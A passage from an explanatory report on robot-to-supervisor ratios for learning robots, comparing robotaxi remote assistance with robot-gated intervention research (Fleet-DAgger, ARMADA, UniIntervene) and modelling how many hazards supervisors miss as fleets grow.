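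Robotaxis and parcel arms run policies that work most of the time, and their remote staff can learn the typical questions. A learning robot fails more often, and its failures change with each new policy. If one person supervises 40 arms that each make 20 attempts an hour, and 5% of the attempts leave an object where the arm can't reach it, that person has 40 hard resets to do every hour. At 90 seconds each, including the walk, the resets take the whole hour, leaving no time to watch the arms or record demonstrations.

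A robotaxi is also built to reach a safe state without help. Several of the companies that answered the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey described a "minimal risk condition", which usually means the car pulls over if it can't reach its remote staff in time. A car waiting at the kerb loses money but is unlikely to hurt anyone, so remote staff can let it wait. Markey's office points out that this fallback assumes the car can get off the road without guidance.

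Many learning robots have no safe state as reliable as a car's. An arm that freezes while tilting a cup of coffee over a keyboard keeps spilling it, and a mobile robot that stops in a doorway may block a fire exit. Even where stopping is safe, the robot has to recognise when to stop. A car's software is built to detect people and other vehicles, but a policy that has just learned to wipe tables may be unable to detect a child's hand on the table.

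The most important difference is that Waymo's driving software has to avoid collisions by itself. Waymo states that its remote agents do not continuously monitor a vehicle or a group of vehicles. They respond to specific requests, and the software can use or reject their advice. News reports often describe them as overseeing or monitoring the cars, which suggests closer attention than their job involves. If a car fails to detect a cyclist, nobody in the remote centre will notice in time, and the company doesn't claim otherwise.

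On an office floor with learning robots, the supervisor has to watch for hazards. In the glance model, one person who looked at 40 robots in turn would catch 4% of the 10-second hazards and 29% of the 60-second ones. A supervisor who looked at a robot only when it called, as a Waymo agent does, would catch almost none of the hazards that robots fail to report.

Remote advice can also cause harm. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. All seven companies had assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A learning robot is probably less able to recognise a bad answer, so the person answering its questions needs enough time to answer correctly.

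Tesla's remote staff do both jobs. They can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour, according to the company's response to the senator's office. While driving, each person is occupied with one car, as in any teleoperation, so a ratio for Tesla would depend heavily on how often staff drive.

A better comparison for a learning robot is a robotaxi that still has a safety driver in the car, ready to take over. At that stage, each person supervises at most one car. WeRide's plan for 10 cars per person in Abu Dhabi came after it received a permit to run without anyone in the car. Robotaxi companies raised their ratios after their software had taken over the job of preventing harm, and a project that copies those ratios before its own software can do that job skips the step that made them possible.

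The comparison is closest for arms that work behind barriers, where nobody can walk within their reach. If these arms also stop and call for help when they are stuck, their supervisor's job is much like the crew chief's, with hard resets added. The ratio can then rise until resets and queues fill the supervisor's time. The earlier calculations suggest that this happens well below 40 robots per person while the policy is still poor.

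### The figures side by side

The table lists each published ratio with the job and the protections behind it. "Basis unclear" means the source doesn't specify whether the number covers all the cars a company owns or only those in service. Only the AutoRT and HELP rows describe people who watch several robots to prevent harm.

| Project | Year | Robots per person | What the figure counts | The person's job | Protections | Who says so |
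|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRT, mobile robots | 2024 | 3 to 5 | Robots one person supervised at once | Watching, driving, resetting | Line of sight, force limit, stop button, set region, task filter | Ahn and colleagues |
| AutoRT, stationary robots | 2024 | Up to 8 | Robots one person watched at once | Watching, resetting | As above, and the robots stay in place | Ahn and colleagues |
| HELP | 2026 | 6 overall, 12 for the floor operator | 12 robots, two people | One watches and resets, the other drives | Floor operator on site, program that flags robots in trouble | The method's developers |
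| Home-cleaning robot, San Francisco | 2026 | 1 | One robot, one remote operator | Driving | Constant human control | Los Angeles Times |
| WeRide, China | 2024 | 10 | Vehicles per remote assistant, basis unclear | Answering the cars' requests | Car drives itself | WeRide, to investors |
| WeRide, China | 2025 | 40 | Vehicles per remote assistant, basis unclear | Answering the cars' requests | Car drives itself | WeRide, to investors |
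| WeRide, Abu Dhabi | 2025 | 10, as a goal | Vehicles per person, basis unclear | Answering the cars' requests | Car drives itself | WeRide, to investors |
| WeRide, Saudi Arabia | 2026 | 3 | Cars per operator, basis unclear | Answering the cars' requests | Not described | Elektroniktidningen, second-hand |
| Pony AI | 2026 | 20 | Vehicles per operator, basis unclear | Answering the cars' requests | Not described | Elektroniktidningen, second-hand |
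| Waymo | 2026 | 43, derived | Whole fleet divided by agents on duty | Answering the cars' requests, handling emergencies | Car drives itself, can reject advice and can stop safely | A newsletter, from Waymo's figures |

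## Robots that decide when to ask for help

A remote assistant can serve dozens of robotaxis because the cars send a request when they need an answer and nobody watches them in between. Researchers have built similar systems for learning robots, using software to decide when a robot needs a person, and these have cut the time people spend correcting robots. But the software mostly detects robots that are stuck or failing at their task, so it can miss a robot that causes harm while its task is going well.

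### Human-gated and robot-gated intervention

In human-gated intervention, a person decides when to take over a robot and when to hand control back. Yu and colleagues used a human-gated method to build the starting policy in *Learning from Fleet Experience*. They point out that such methods usually need teleoperators to monitor the robots, and that it is hard to add teleoperators as fast as robots.

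In robot-gated intervention, software continually scores each robot and requests help when the score passes a threshold. The score can reflect how much several versions of the policy disagree about the next movement, how unfamiliar the scene looks compared with the training data, or how likely a failure seems.

Only robot gating, where robots decide when to ask for help, lets one person supervise far more robots than they can watch, because the supervisor is limited by the number of requests rather than the number of robots. With human gating, the supervisor has to watch the robots and decide when to step in. Looking at each of 100 robots for 5 seconds takes more than eight minutes. But if each robot needs one minute of help every four hours, answering their requests takes only 25 minutes of each hour. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fleet-DAgger* that human-gated methods don't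 scale to large fleets because people can't focus on many robots at once and get tired.

The drawback is that the supervisor no longer sees problems the software doesn't flag. A person watching an arm may notice it pushing a glass towards the edge of the table, but a person waiting for requests finds out only if the software detects the problem.

### Copying a person's choices

An early attempt to stretch one person's attention automated only the choice of which robot to help. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, had a person manage four simulated robots, few enough to keep an eye on, and recorded which one the person chose to drive at each moment. They trained a model to give each robot a score φ that explained these choices, using the rule

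P(person picks robot i) = e^φ(i) / Σ e^φ(j), summed over all robots j

The score of each robot depends only on its own situation, so the same model can rank 12 robots as easily as four.

Twelve people then managed 12 simulated robots that had to cross a video-game map full of hazards. In one condition they chose robots themselves, and in the other the software switched them to the highest-scoring robot at regular intervals. The fleet did significantly better when the software chose. An earlier version only highlighted the suggested robot, and people found it confusing. Lewis and colleagues had found little benefit from directing people to robots, but their software ranked repairs by length, while this model imitated each person's priorities.

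The test on real hardware was much smaller, with one of the researchers driving up to three small wheeled robots around a course after training the model with two. The method also requires the person to work without a break, because it always picks a robot for them to drive, even when none needs help. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the model can at best match the person's own judgement. If someone never reacted to a certain hazard while supervising four robots, the model has no basis for directing them to it when they supervise 12.

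### Sharing several people among many robots

Hoque and colleagues extended the problem to several supervisors and called it interactive fleet learning. N robots work in parallel, each on its own copy of the task, and share one policy. M people help them, where M is much smaller than N. The people's corrections go into the training data, so a correction to one robot improves the policy for all.

A fault is a state from which the robot can't continue, such as when it has fallen or an object is out of reach. A person assigned to a robot in a fault state does a hard reset, which takes a fixed number of timesteps. A person assigned to any other robot teleoperates it.

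At every timestep, an allocation policy decides who helps which robot. It produces a matrix with N rows and M columns, in which a 1 means that the person is helping that robot. No row or column can contain more than one 1, since each robot gets at most one helper and each person helps at most one robot. With four robots and two people, it might look like this:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
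| Robot 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Robot 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot 4 | 0 | 0 |

Person 1 is helping robot 2, person 2 is helping robot 3, and the other two robots run by themselves.

The allocation policy should maximise the return on human effort (ROHE), which is the fleet's performance divided by the human time spent helping it:

ROHE = E[ (M / N) × Σ r(t) / (1 + Σ h(t)) ], with both sums over t from 0 to T

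- E is the average over the possible ways a run can go.
- M / N is the number of people divided by the number of robots, which adjusts for the size of the fleet and its staff.
- r(t) is the reward that all the robots together earn at timestep t. In the main tests, each completed task earns 1.
- h(t) is the number of people helping a robot at timestep t, which is the number of 1s in the matrix. Hoque and colleagues write it as the squared Frobenius norm of the matrix, the sum of its squared entries.
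- T is how long the fleet operates.
- The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when nobody helps.

The tests measure human time in units of 100 timesteps. Suppose 100 robots with ten supervisors complete 500 tasks with 200 units of help. The return on human effort is 0.1 × 500 / 201, or about 0.25. If the same 500 tasks took only 100 units of help, the return would be about 0.5.

A fleet can score well on this measure by not asking for help. If the same 100 robots complete only ten tasks but get no help, the return on human effort is 0.1 × 10 / 1 = 1, four times as high as in the first case. Hoque and colleagues saw a similar effect in one simulated task, where a variant of their method scored very well early on because it requested hardly any help, although it completed few tasks.

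The ratio also counts only the time spent helping, so a supervisor who watches for danger all shift adds nothing to the denominator. Harm affects the ratio only through lost reward and the time needed for a reset, whether the robot has dropped a cube or injured someone. Hoque and colleagues mention that a safety-critical project could instead minimise the number of faults.

### How Fleet-DAgger allocates people

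Fleet-DAgger is a family of allocation methods. The name comes from DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, an older method that collects a person's actions in situations the robot got itself into and adds them to the training data. Each member of the family uses a different rule to score how urgently a robot needs help. At every timestep, the software does the following:

1. It scores every robot and sorts the robots by score.
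2. It leaves people who are in the middle of a hard reset where they are.
3. It leaves people who have just started teleoperating where they are until a minimum time has passed, so that they don't jump back and forth between robots.
4. After that, it leaves them with the same robot if that robot still has high priority.
5. It sends each free person to the highest-scoring robot that has no helper.
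6. It sends nobody to a robot with a score of zero, even if people are free.

The system then trains the shared policy on all the teleoperation data collected so far.

Hoque and colleagues propose ranking robots for human help by constraint violation, then uncertainty, then risk (C.U.R.). Robots in a fault state come first because they do nothing until someone resets them. Robots whose policy is uncertain come second. The software measures uncertainty by how much several neural networks, trained on different parts of the data, disagree about the next action. Robots at risk of a fault come last, and a separate model trained on recorded faults estimates that risk.

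The order changes at the start of training, when the software leaves faulted robots idle for the first 250 to 2,500 of 10,000 timesteps, depending on the task. The policy is still poor and the robots would soon fail again, so people's time is better spent teleoperating a few robots and improving the policy.

This ranking suits output better than safety. A fallen robot gets help before one that is about to fall, even though the fallen robot can usually wait and the other can't. The order matters only when there are too few free people to help every robot at once.

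### Tests with 100 simulated robots and four real arms

Hoque and colleagues tested the method in simulation with 100 robots and ten supervisors, or ten robots per supervisor. The three tasks were to make a humanoid robot walk, make a four-legged robot walk, and turn a cube in a robotic hand without dropping it. The supervisors were programs that had already learned these tasks. In all three, C.U.R. completed the task most often and had the highest return on human effort, up to 8.8 times higher than that of the other methods tested.

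One of those methods sent people to robots at random, with about the same total amount of help, so comparing against it shows how much the choice of robot matters. After training, the researchers ran each policy for another 10,000 timesteps with hard resets but no teleoperation, and counted the completed tasks.

| Task | C.U.R. | Random choice | Uncertainty first, then faults | Fully trained supervisor |
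|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | 771 | 746 | 618 | 894 |
| Four-legged walking | 257 | 207 | 257 | 293 |
| Turning a cube in the hand | 6,033 | 7,360 | 3,032 | 21,609 |

Giving help at random produced almost as good a policy as C.U.R. in the humanoid task and a better one in the hand task. Much of the benefit seems to come from getting corrections at all.

They also varied the number of supervisors for the 100 walking robots. The fleet completed more tasks with 25 or 50 supervisors than with ten, but the return on human effort was highest with ten. With one supervisor, the robots fell faster than the supervisor could reset them, so it did nothing else. The method therefore didn't make 100 robots per person workable, even for a supervisor that never got tired or distracted.

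The physical test used four robot arms and two people, who pushed small blocks to a goal by remote control and reset the blocks by hand. C.U.R. again did best on return on human effort, completed tasks, hard resets and idle time, but by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues suggest two reasons for the small margin. The risk model was harder to train on camera images than on the exact data available in simulation. People may also choose any of several equally good pushes, which makes the policy look uncertain when it doesn't need help.

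They list these assumptions as limits of their formulation:

- All supervisors are equally skilled and act in the same way.
- All robots have the same sensors and movements.
- The robots work independently of each other.
- People have perfect situational awareness and switch between robots without delay.
- Every hard reset takes the same time.
- All robots run in step, with no network delay.

The assumption about awareness and switching matters most for a supervision ratio. In the simulations, a supervisor could leave one robot after five timesteps and immediately be fully effective with the next robot. A real person first has to work out what each new robot was doing, and in the earlier queue example this extra time lengthened the waits considerably.

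In *IIFL*, Datta, Hoque and colleagues (2023) dropped the assumption that all supervisors act alike. If one person steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, an ordinary policy may learn the average and drive straight into the obstacle. Their policy instead scores every possible action, so it can learn that both directions are good. To measure uncertainty, they train two such policies and compare the full range of actions each one favours.

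Datta and colleagues repeated the block-pushing test with an obstacle in the middle of each table. When both ways around it were equally long, one person pushed the block clockwise and the other counterclockwise. The new method completed 36 tasks per trial, against seven for the earlier fleet method, and its return on human effort was 0.71 against 0.13. But it still needed 37 hard resets per trial, only about a fifth fewer than the earlier fleet method's 47. A similar policy trained only on recorded demonstrations, without corrections, needed 35. Datta and colleagues think the trials were too short for the policy to learn to avoid collisions.

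### Detecting a failed attempt

The earlier methods request help when the policy is unsure or a fault seems likely. *ARMADA* instead checks whether an attempt still looks like a successful one. Its detector, FLOAT, compares everything the robot has seen so far in an attempt with recordings of people doing the same task and measures the distance to the closest one. If the distance exceeds a threshold based on earlier successful attempts, the robot calls for help. It then moves back to a point before things went wrong while a person puts the objects back, and the person takes over from there.

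Wenye Yu and colleagues tested ARMADA on four tasks, such as hanging a mug on a holder and folding a towel. They compared it with Sirius, a human-gated method that needs someone to watch the robot full time. After two rounds of retraining, the human intervention rate had fallen by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and by 8.8 with Sirius. The paper gives no formula for this rate, so it is hard to compare with rates from other work. Part of ARMADA's larger drop comes from its higher starting point, because its rewinding made it need more human intervention than Sirius in the first round.

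In a separate test with 20-minute rounds, three robot arms folded towels at the same time in different surroundings. They yielded more than twice as much human correction data as one arm did in the same time. Someone still had to reset the scene by hand, which the researchers call a temporary solution.

The paper reports an average detection accuracy of nearly 95% over the four tasks, but results varied widely by task. FLOAT gave a warning in 98% of failed attempts at pouring marbles into a bowl and in 78% of failed attempts at hanging the mug. It gave false alarms in 9% of successful pouring attempts and 18% of successful mug-hanging attempts. Warnings counted no matter how late they came, and the researchers describe a case in which FLOAT reacted to an early mistake only after a noticeable delay.

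### Replacing the person's corrections

Two systems from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore also automate the correction, so that people step in only when the software can't recover. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to estimate how close the robot is to finishing its task. If the estimate stays flat or falls for a while, a second policy steers the robot towards a more promising state it has reached before.

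In tests on five tasks, people controlled the robot for 14.6% of its training steps, compared with 34.3% for HiL-SERL, in which an operator watches the robot and corrects it while it learns by trial and error. The average success rate was 88%, compared with 81% for HiL-SERL.

The trigger detects a lack of progress. Deng and colleagues argue that the main demand on people in this kind of training comes from attempts that are safe but make no progress. They say people are still needed for rare or unsafe failures. For example, if an arm pushes a glass aside while reaching for a cup, its estimated progress keeps rising, so the trigger would not fire.

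*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that learns during training when to let the policy run, when to steer the arm back to a recorded demonstration, and when to hand over to a hand-structured program that plans the task from the positions of the objects. The software also regularly makes the policy run without help to see how good it has become. People controlled the robot for 0.77% of the training steps, against 54% for HiL-SERL. Help of all kinds, most of it automated, made up 56% of the steps in *UniIntervene++*.

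Both systems used a single robot arm. The experiment doesn't show that one person could serve 130 arms, the number obtained by dividing 100% by 0.77%. People could still take over at any time as a safety override, and Lin and colleagues report that this happened mainly early in training, when the policy might enter unsafe states. The 0.77% counts the time a person had the controls but not the time spent watching for a reason to take them.

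HiL-SERL's intervention rate for wiping a whiteboard was 30.5% in the first paper and 63.1% in the second, although both papers used the same model of arm and defined the rate as the share of steps under human control. Intervention rates seem to depend heavily on the set-up and on how readily the operator steps in.

The table shows how many robots each experiment ran at once.

| System | Real robots | People with the real robots | Simulated robots |
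|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled Autonomy | 3 | 1 | 12, with one person |
| Fleet-DAgger | 4 | 2 | 100, with ten programs as supervisors |
| IIFL | 4 | 2 | 100, with ten programs as supervisors |
| ARMADA | 3 | Not stated | None |
| UniIntervene | 1 | 1 | None |
| UniIntervene++ | 1 | 1 | None |

No one handled more than three robots in the real-robot tests, and AutoRT's supervisors each covered at least three without robot gating. The evidence that robot gating allows high ratios of robots to people therefore comes from simulations and from extrapolating intervention rates.

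### Hazards that the software misses

The main objection to robot gating is that nobody is watching for the hazards that the software misses. Their number is

missed hazards per hour = N × h × m

where N is the number of robots running, h is the number of hazards per robot per hour, and m is the share of hazards that the detector misses.

Suppose 40 arms each run for eight hours a day and produce a hazard once every 200 hours. Over 100 days, that makes 160 hazards. If the detector misses 22% of them, as FLOAT did with failed attempts to hang the mug, and the robots stop in time whenever it works, about 35 hazards remain.

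One person could answer requests from these arms, or eight people could answer requests and watch five arms each. The table uses the earlier glance model to estimate how many of the 35 hazards end in harm, depending on how fast the hazards develop.

| Time to harm | One person answering requests | Eight people, each watching five arms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 35 | 31 |
| 10 seconds | 35 | 24 |
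| 30 seconds | 35 | 0 |

Forty arms produce 160 hazards whoever supervises them, so the number of robots matters less than how many of the missed hazards a watcher would have caught. Watchers would have caught all of the slow ones but very few of the fast ones, so the project loses little on fast hazards by giving up the watchers. The table also overstates how much watchers would catch, since they would have other work to do and might look less carefully at a robot that hasn't called.

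The miss rate is the least reliable number in the example because ARMADA counted an attempt as a failure only if the robot didn't complete its task in time. By that definition, an arm that knocks a glass off the table and then hangs up the mug has succeeded, and a detector that raises no alarm counts as correct. For hazards that don't disturb the task, the miss rate could be close to 100%, which would mean nearly 160 cases of harm instead of 35.

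A robot with two failure detectors may still miss some failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor with one detector for erratic movements and another for steady movements that don't advance the task. Its developers caution that these two categories may not cover every kind of failure. For example, an arm that smoothly pushes a glass aside while doing its task fits neither category.

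Measuring the miss rate is also slow. To be 95% confident that it is below 5%, a project would need to record 59 hazards in a row without a miss, and someone has to find those hazards without relying on the detector. At one hazard per 200 robot-hours, that takes 11,800 robot-hours, or 37 eight-hour days for the 40 arms. By then, the robots may be running a different policy with a different miss rate.

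Defenders of robot gating can reply that force limits, barriers and software boundaries can prevent harm, so the detector shouldn't have to. If these protections made 90% of the hazards harmless, 35 cases of harm in 100 days would become three or four. A person could check a random sample of the recordings to find what the protections don't cover.

The first part of this reply is strong for hazards that engineers can foresee, such as a glass near the edge of a table. It is weaker for robots that move among people or pick up whatever they find, because these robots can cause harm in more ways and engineers can add fewer barriers to prevent it.

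Checking a sample of recordings rarely finds harm, and only after it has happened. Someone who reviewed 2% of the recordings would probably see at most one of the 35 missed hazards. They would learn more from near misses. If there were 20 near misses for every case of harm, the same sample would contain about 14. Reviewing the sample at four times normal speed would take about an hour and a half a day. The reviewer could then tell the engineers which protections to add.

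Protections and sampled checks together are enough for arms behind barriers that handle light, cheap objects, where the worst likely result of a missed hazard is something broken. In an office or a home, the first missed hazard could injure someone, so a person still has to watch the learning robots. Robot gating is useful there mainly for passing corrections to someone else, as HELP does with its teleoperator. That lets each teleoperator serve more robots, but it doesn't increase the number that the person on the floor can safely watch.

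## Data throughput against the ability to intervene

Giving a supervisor another robot produces more recordings, but it also adds hazards and takes some of the supervisor's attention away from the other robots. Whether the robot is worth adding depends on how much its data improves the policy and how much harm the supervisor fails to prevent. Published results suggest that a robot working alone usually produces less useful data than a person who demonstrates or corrects, which is a reason besides safety not to have one person supervise too many robots at once.

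### What AutoRT's robots produced

The table breaks down AutoRT's output by method to show how much of its data came from robots working alone. The last two columns are the attempts multiplied by the success rates.

| Method | Attempts | Success rate | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted picking program | 73,293 | 21% | about 15,400 | about 57,900 |
| Teleoperation | 3,060 | 82% | about 2,500 | about 550 |
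| RT-2, the learned policy | 936 | 4.7% | 44 | about 890 |

In the trials by Ahn and colleagues, people controlled the robots in 4% of the attempts and produced 14% of the successes. The robots working alone produced the remaining successes and almost 59,000 failures, any of which could leave an object out of reach. The researchers ran RT-2 less often once they saw how rarely it succeeded.

Success counts are a poor measure of how useful the data is, because the scripted program only picked things up, while people did the more complex tasks. Ahn and colleagues therefore judged the project mainly by the variety of its data. Even the scripted recordings showed more varied scenes than the entirely teleoperated data used to train RT-1, an earlier Google policy. But the movements were much more varied when a person controlled the robot.

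AutoRT picked a method at random for each attempt and gave teleoperation a probability below 1/N, where N is the number of robots per person. If all attempts take equally long and teleoperation has probability p, an average of N × p robots need a driver at any moment. One person can drive only one robot at a time, so p cannot exceed 1/N, which is 20% with five robots and 12.5% with eight. Teleoperation's overall share in the project was far lower, at 4%, possibly because demonstrations lasted longer than scripted picks or because some shifts recorded none.

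Ahn and colleagues put demonstrations first, at the risk of leaving the other robots waiting longer for help. The extra robots added scripted picks and also slightly increased the hours of demonstrations each person recorded, because a robot could drive itself to a new scene, while a person with one robot would have had to reset the old one. At the limit of 1/N, however, the supervisor would be driving a robot all the time and could watch the others only in passing.

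To check that the data was useful, the researchers retrained RT-1 on an equal mix of its original data and AutoRT's. They also trained a version that used only the teleoperated part of AutoRT's data.

| Training data | Picking from different heights | Wiping |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1's original data | 0 of 24 | 1 of 10 |
| With all AutoRT data | 3 of 24 | 3 of 10 |
| With AutoRT's teleoperated data only | 0 of 24 | 2 of 10 |

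The gain in picking appeared only when the training included the robots' own attempts, nearly all of which were picks. Neither autonomous method did any wiping, so those recordings can't have taught wiping directly. The numbers are too small to settle much. If the versions with and without the autonomous data were equally good at picking, all three successes would go to the same version about a quarter of the time. Ahn and colleagues call the test a sanity check and the gains modest, and note that a dataset with so many different tasks has few examples of each.

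### More demonstrations or more autonomous data

Mirchandani and colleagues compared the two kinds of data more thoroughly, in more than 10,000 real-world trials and more than 100 hours of autonomous collection. They divided human effort into environment design (building resets, success detectors and safeguards) and supervision (mostly recording demonstrations). They argue that combining a few demonstrations with a lot of autonomous practice hardly reduces the total effort, though many researchers hope this mix needs the least. They illustrate this with a conceptual curve and didn't add up hours of work.

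Environment design took so much effort that the researchers had to simplify the task repeatedly. They began with folding a sock, but a detector trained on about 900 recordings still misjudged 10% to 20% of the results. Hanging the oven mitt was easier to judge, but the mitts got stuck and the success rate drifted, as described earlier. They then settled on rigid objects.

They then compared the data on two real tasks (hanging a roll of tape on a hook and fitting a nut on a peg) and five simulated ones. They trained a policy on a few demonstrations, let it practise alone, kept only its successful attempts, and trained a new policy on an equal mix of those attempts and the demonstrations. The table compares this method with recording more demonstrations.

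| Task | A few demonstrations | The same, plus autonomous successes | More demonstrations, no autonomous data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tape on a hook (real) | 20: 44% | plus 320: 46% | 50: 80% |
| Nut on a peg (real) | 50: 44% | plus 250: 64% | 100: 53% |
| Square nut on a peg (simulated) | 10: 15.5% | plus 500: 16% | 50: 44.5% |
| Soup can in a basket (simulated) | 2: 16.5% | plus 100: 45.5% | 5: 54.5% |
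| Book in a caddy (simulated) | 2: 40.5% | plus 100: 33% | 5: 51.5% |
| Stacked bowls (simulated) | 2: 50.5% | plus 100: 54% | 5: 83% |
| Mug on a plate (simulated) | 2: 58% | plus 100: 82.5% | 5: 79% |

Adding human demonstrations worked better than adding autonomous data in five of the seven tasks, sometimes by a wide margin. For stacking bowls, three more demonstrations helped far more than 100 autonomous successes. Autonomous data did better on the real nut and mug tasks, but neither lead is large enough to rule out chance. Mirchandani and colleagues conclude that additional human data is significantly better than even ten times as much autonomous data.

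Repeating the practice helped in some simulated tasks. The soup-can policy, which started from two demonstrations, reached 78% success after three rounds. In both real tasks, however, success rose by about 10 percentage points in the first round and fell in the second, by 5 points for the tape and 11 for the nut.

One likely reason is that a policy succeeds mostly in situations it already handles well, so training on its successes improves it little. Human demonstrations that started near earlier failures helped more than the same number of random demonstrations, but autonomous successes that started there helped no more than random ones. Supervisors can therefore get more from the same driving time by starting demonstrations where the robots have failed. Software can log those starting positions, so nobody has to watch the failures.

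### What pretrained policies change

Mirchandani and colleagues trained each policy from scratch on a single task, and they caution that large-scale pretraining might change the result. Later studies with pretrained policies have reached conflicting conclusions.

*Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, 2026) makes the best case for autonomous data. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, first draws a path for the gripper on the camera image. At each step, the pretrained policy proposes five movements, and the software picks the one closest to that path. Zhang and Shah then retrained the policy on 20 to 100 of the successful attempts. On four real tasks, this worked about as well as retraining on the same number of human demonstrations. With 50 recordings of picking up a computer mouse, the success rate was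 65% using the robot's own attempts and 60% using human demonstrations, a difference of one attempt in the 20 trials each policy had. The study compared the methods by number of recordings, not by hours of human time.

In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained policy to move a chess king between named squares and tested each version in 1,000 simulated trials. Adding 1,000 of the policy's own attempts to 1,000 demonstrations did not measurably improve it, and neither did adding 10,000 to 10,000. They tried keeping only the successes, labelling each attempt as good or bad, and letting a program correct the robot when it was about to fail. The study covers one task, with one training run per setting.

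The two studies may have reached different results because the path in Zhang and Shah's experiments gave the robot guidance that its policy lacked, so its recordings were better than its usual attempts. Kripner and Straka's policy had already learned from many demonstrations of the same move, and most of their methods only sorted its own attempts.

Recordings of a robot's own attempts may also become more useful later. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) uses simulation to compare several ways of reusing them. The existing methods did worse than a method that ignored the attempts on at least four of five tasks. A new method, which uses later versions of the policy to work out what the robot should have done and treats the answer as approximate, did better than ignoring them on almost every task. A project that can wait for its policy to improve therefore has more reason to collect autonomous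 data than one that needs results soon.

Corrections seem to improve a robot more than either demonstrations or data it collects alone, but they need a person who is watching. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) gave operators a motorised copy of the robot's arms that followed its movements, so that an operator could take over by touching the grip. On eight tasks, four of them long household jobs such as making breakfast bowls, 100 extra demonstrations raised the success rate by an average of 32.7 percentage points, while 100 attempts with corrections raised it by 68.3 points. In their simulated comparison, the best training method used the demonstrations and the corrected parts and discarded what the robot had done alone. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in clothes folding, where extra demonstrations helped less and less but corrections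 at points of failure kept helping.

Collecting this kind of data limits how many robots one person can supervise, because an operator with both hands on one robot's controls can't be ready to correct another. But the operator's attention also helps the robot succeed immediately. In *Mulligan*, an operator supervised every attempt and could take over, and 98% of 1,009 attempts at three real tasks succeeded, even though the policy's own success rate was low at first.

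Robots can save a lot of labour when the task doesn't need a person's skill. *AuRA* (2026) describes a robot that handles objects so that software can build digital models of them. Each usable model took 32.7 seconds of human labour, compared with 100.6 seconds when an expert handled the objects and 284.4 seconds on average across amateurs, trained users and experts. The robot took 126.7 seconds per model, so one person could keep at most about four such robots busy.

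### Combining the queue and glance models

The earlier queue model estimates how much more data a fleet produces when its supervisor takes on another robot, and the glance model estimates how many more hazards the supervisor misses. As before, each robot runs for 10 minutes on average and then needs 1 minute of help, and the supervisor looks at each robot in turn for 5 seconds. Hazards start only on working robots and take 10 seconds to cause harm.

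Suppose first that a colleague does all the helping, so the supervisor can watch the whole time. Going from five robots to ten raises the number of working robots from 4.4 to 7.9, a factor of about 1.8, and the share of hazards the supervisor misses from 68% to 84%. The number of missed hazards is proportional to the product of the two, so it rises by a factor of about 2.2. Harm per hour of robot data therefore goes up by about a quarter.

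Most supervisors also help the robots and can't watch while they do. With five robots, they are free to watch 56% of the time, so the share of hazards they catch falls from 32% to about 18%. With ten robots, they are free 21% of the time, and the share falls from 16% to about 3%. The 18% and 3% figures are slightly too low because all the robots are running whenever the supervisor is free, and correcting for this gives 21% and 4%.

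The next table assumes one hazard per 200 hours of robot work and shows what happens over 1,000 hours of a supervisor's time.

| Robots per person | Robot-hours of data | Hazards | Cases of harm if the supervisor only watches | Cases of harm if the supervisor also helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,800 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 4,400 | 22 | 15 | 18 |
| 8 | 6,600 | 33 | 26 | 31 |
| 10 | 7,900 | 39 | 33 | 38 |
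| 15 | 9,600 | 48 | 43 | 48 |

A supervisor who only watches catches about seven hazards in 1,000 hours with either two robots or five, and six with ten. The number doesn't rise with the fleet because the supervisor still checks robots 720 times an hour, so each robot gets fewer checks. Every hazard that the extra robots add therefore ends in harm. A supervisor who also helps the robots catches fewer hazards as the fleet grows, about six with two robots, four with five and one with ten. For this supervisor, an extra robot also reduces the protection of the robots already there.

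Data grows more slowly than the fleet because robots wait for help. Between two and five robots, each extra one adds about 850 robot-hours, but between ten and 15 it adds only about 360. Harm also levels off, since a stopped robot does none, but it grows faster than the data at every step. With ten robots, a supervisor who also helps them misses almost every hazard. The productive ratio in this example is about eight to ten robots per person, but a supervisor who had to catch every 10-second hazard could oversee only one.

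The supervisor's other work widens the gap. If the person with five robots also records demonstrations for 20 minutes an hour, the time left for watching falls from 56% to about 23%, and the share of hazards caught falls to about 7%. Only the robot being driven is safer during a demonstration.

A supervisor who has time to watch can prevent a lot of harm. *HATS* (2026) describes a system in which one person teleoperates while software controls additional arms. In tests staged to end in a collision, the person stopped the arms by voice 90% of the time, while the arms always failed without supervision. The only failure with supervision came from a speech-recognition error. Recognition took 1.5 seconds, long enough for an arm moving at 50 cm per second to travel 75 cm, so voice commands are too slow for the fastest hazards.

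### When extra robots are worth the harm

Going from five robots to ten gives the helping supervisor's project about 3,500 more robot-hours and causes 20 more cases of harm, or one for every 175 extra robot-hours. If a robot-hour of data is worth $10 after running costs, the extra robots pay for themselves only if the average case of harm costs less than $1,750.

A broken glass costs far less than that. But if one case in 100 is an injury that costs $500,000, the average cost per case is at least $5,000, and the project loses money on every robot it adds. Many projects wouldn't accept injuries in exchange for data, however valuable the data. For them, the hazards that could injure someone determine the ratio, regardless of how productive the fleet is.

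Additional autonomous data also becomes less valuable as more is collected, at least in the results from Mirchandani and colleagues, while each additional injury is as bad as the first. An estimate that values every robot-hour equally therefore overstates the benefit of large fleets.

### Where the conflict disappears

In a fenced cell where nobody can be hurt, with cheap objects that can't start a fire, a missed hazard breaks only a cup or a gripper. The queue of robots waiting for help then limits how many one person can supervise. The survey *Physical AI* gives the example of QT-Opt, in which seven arms made over 580,000 grasp attempts in about 800 robot-hours, or one every five seconds per arm, with simple resets and success checks.

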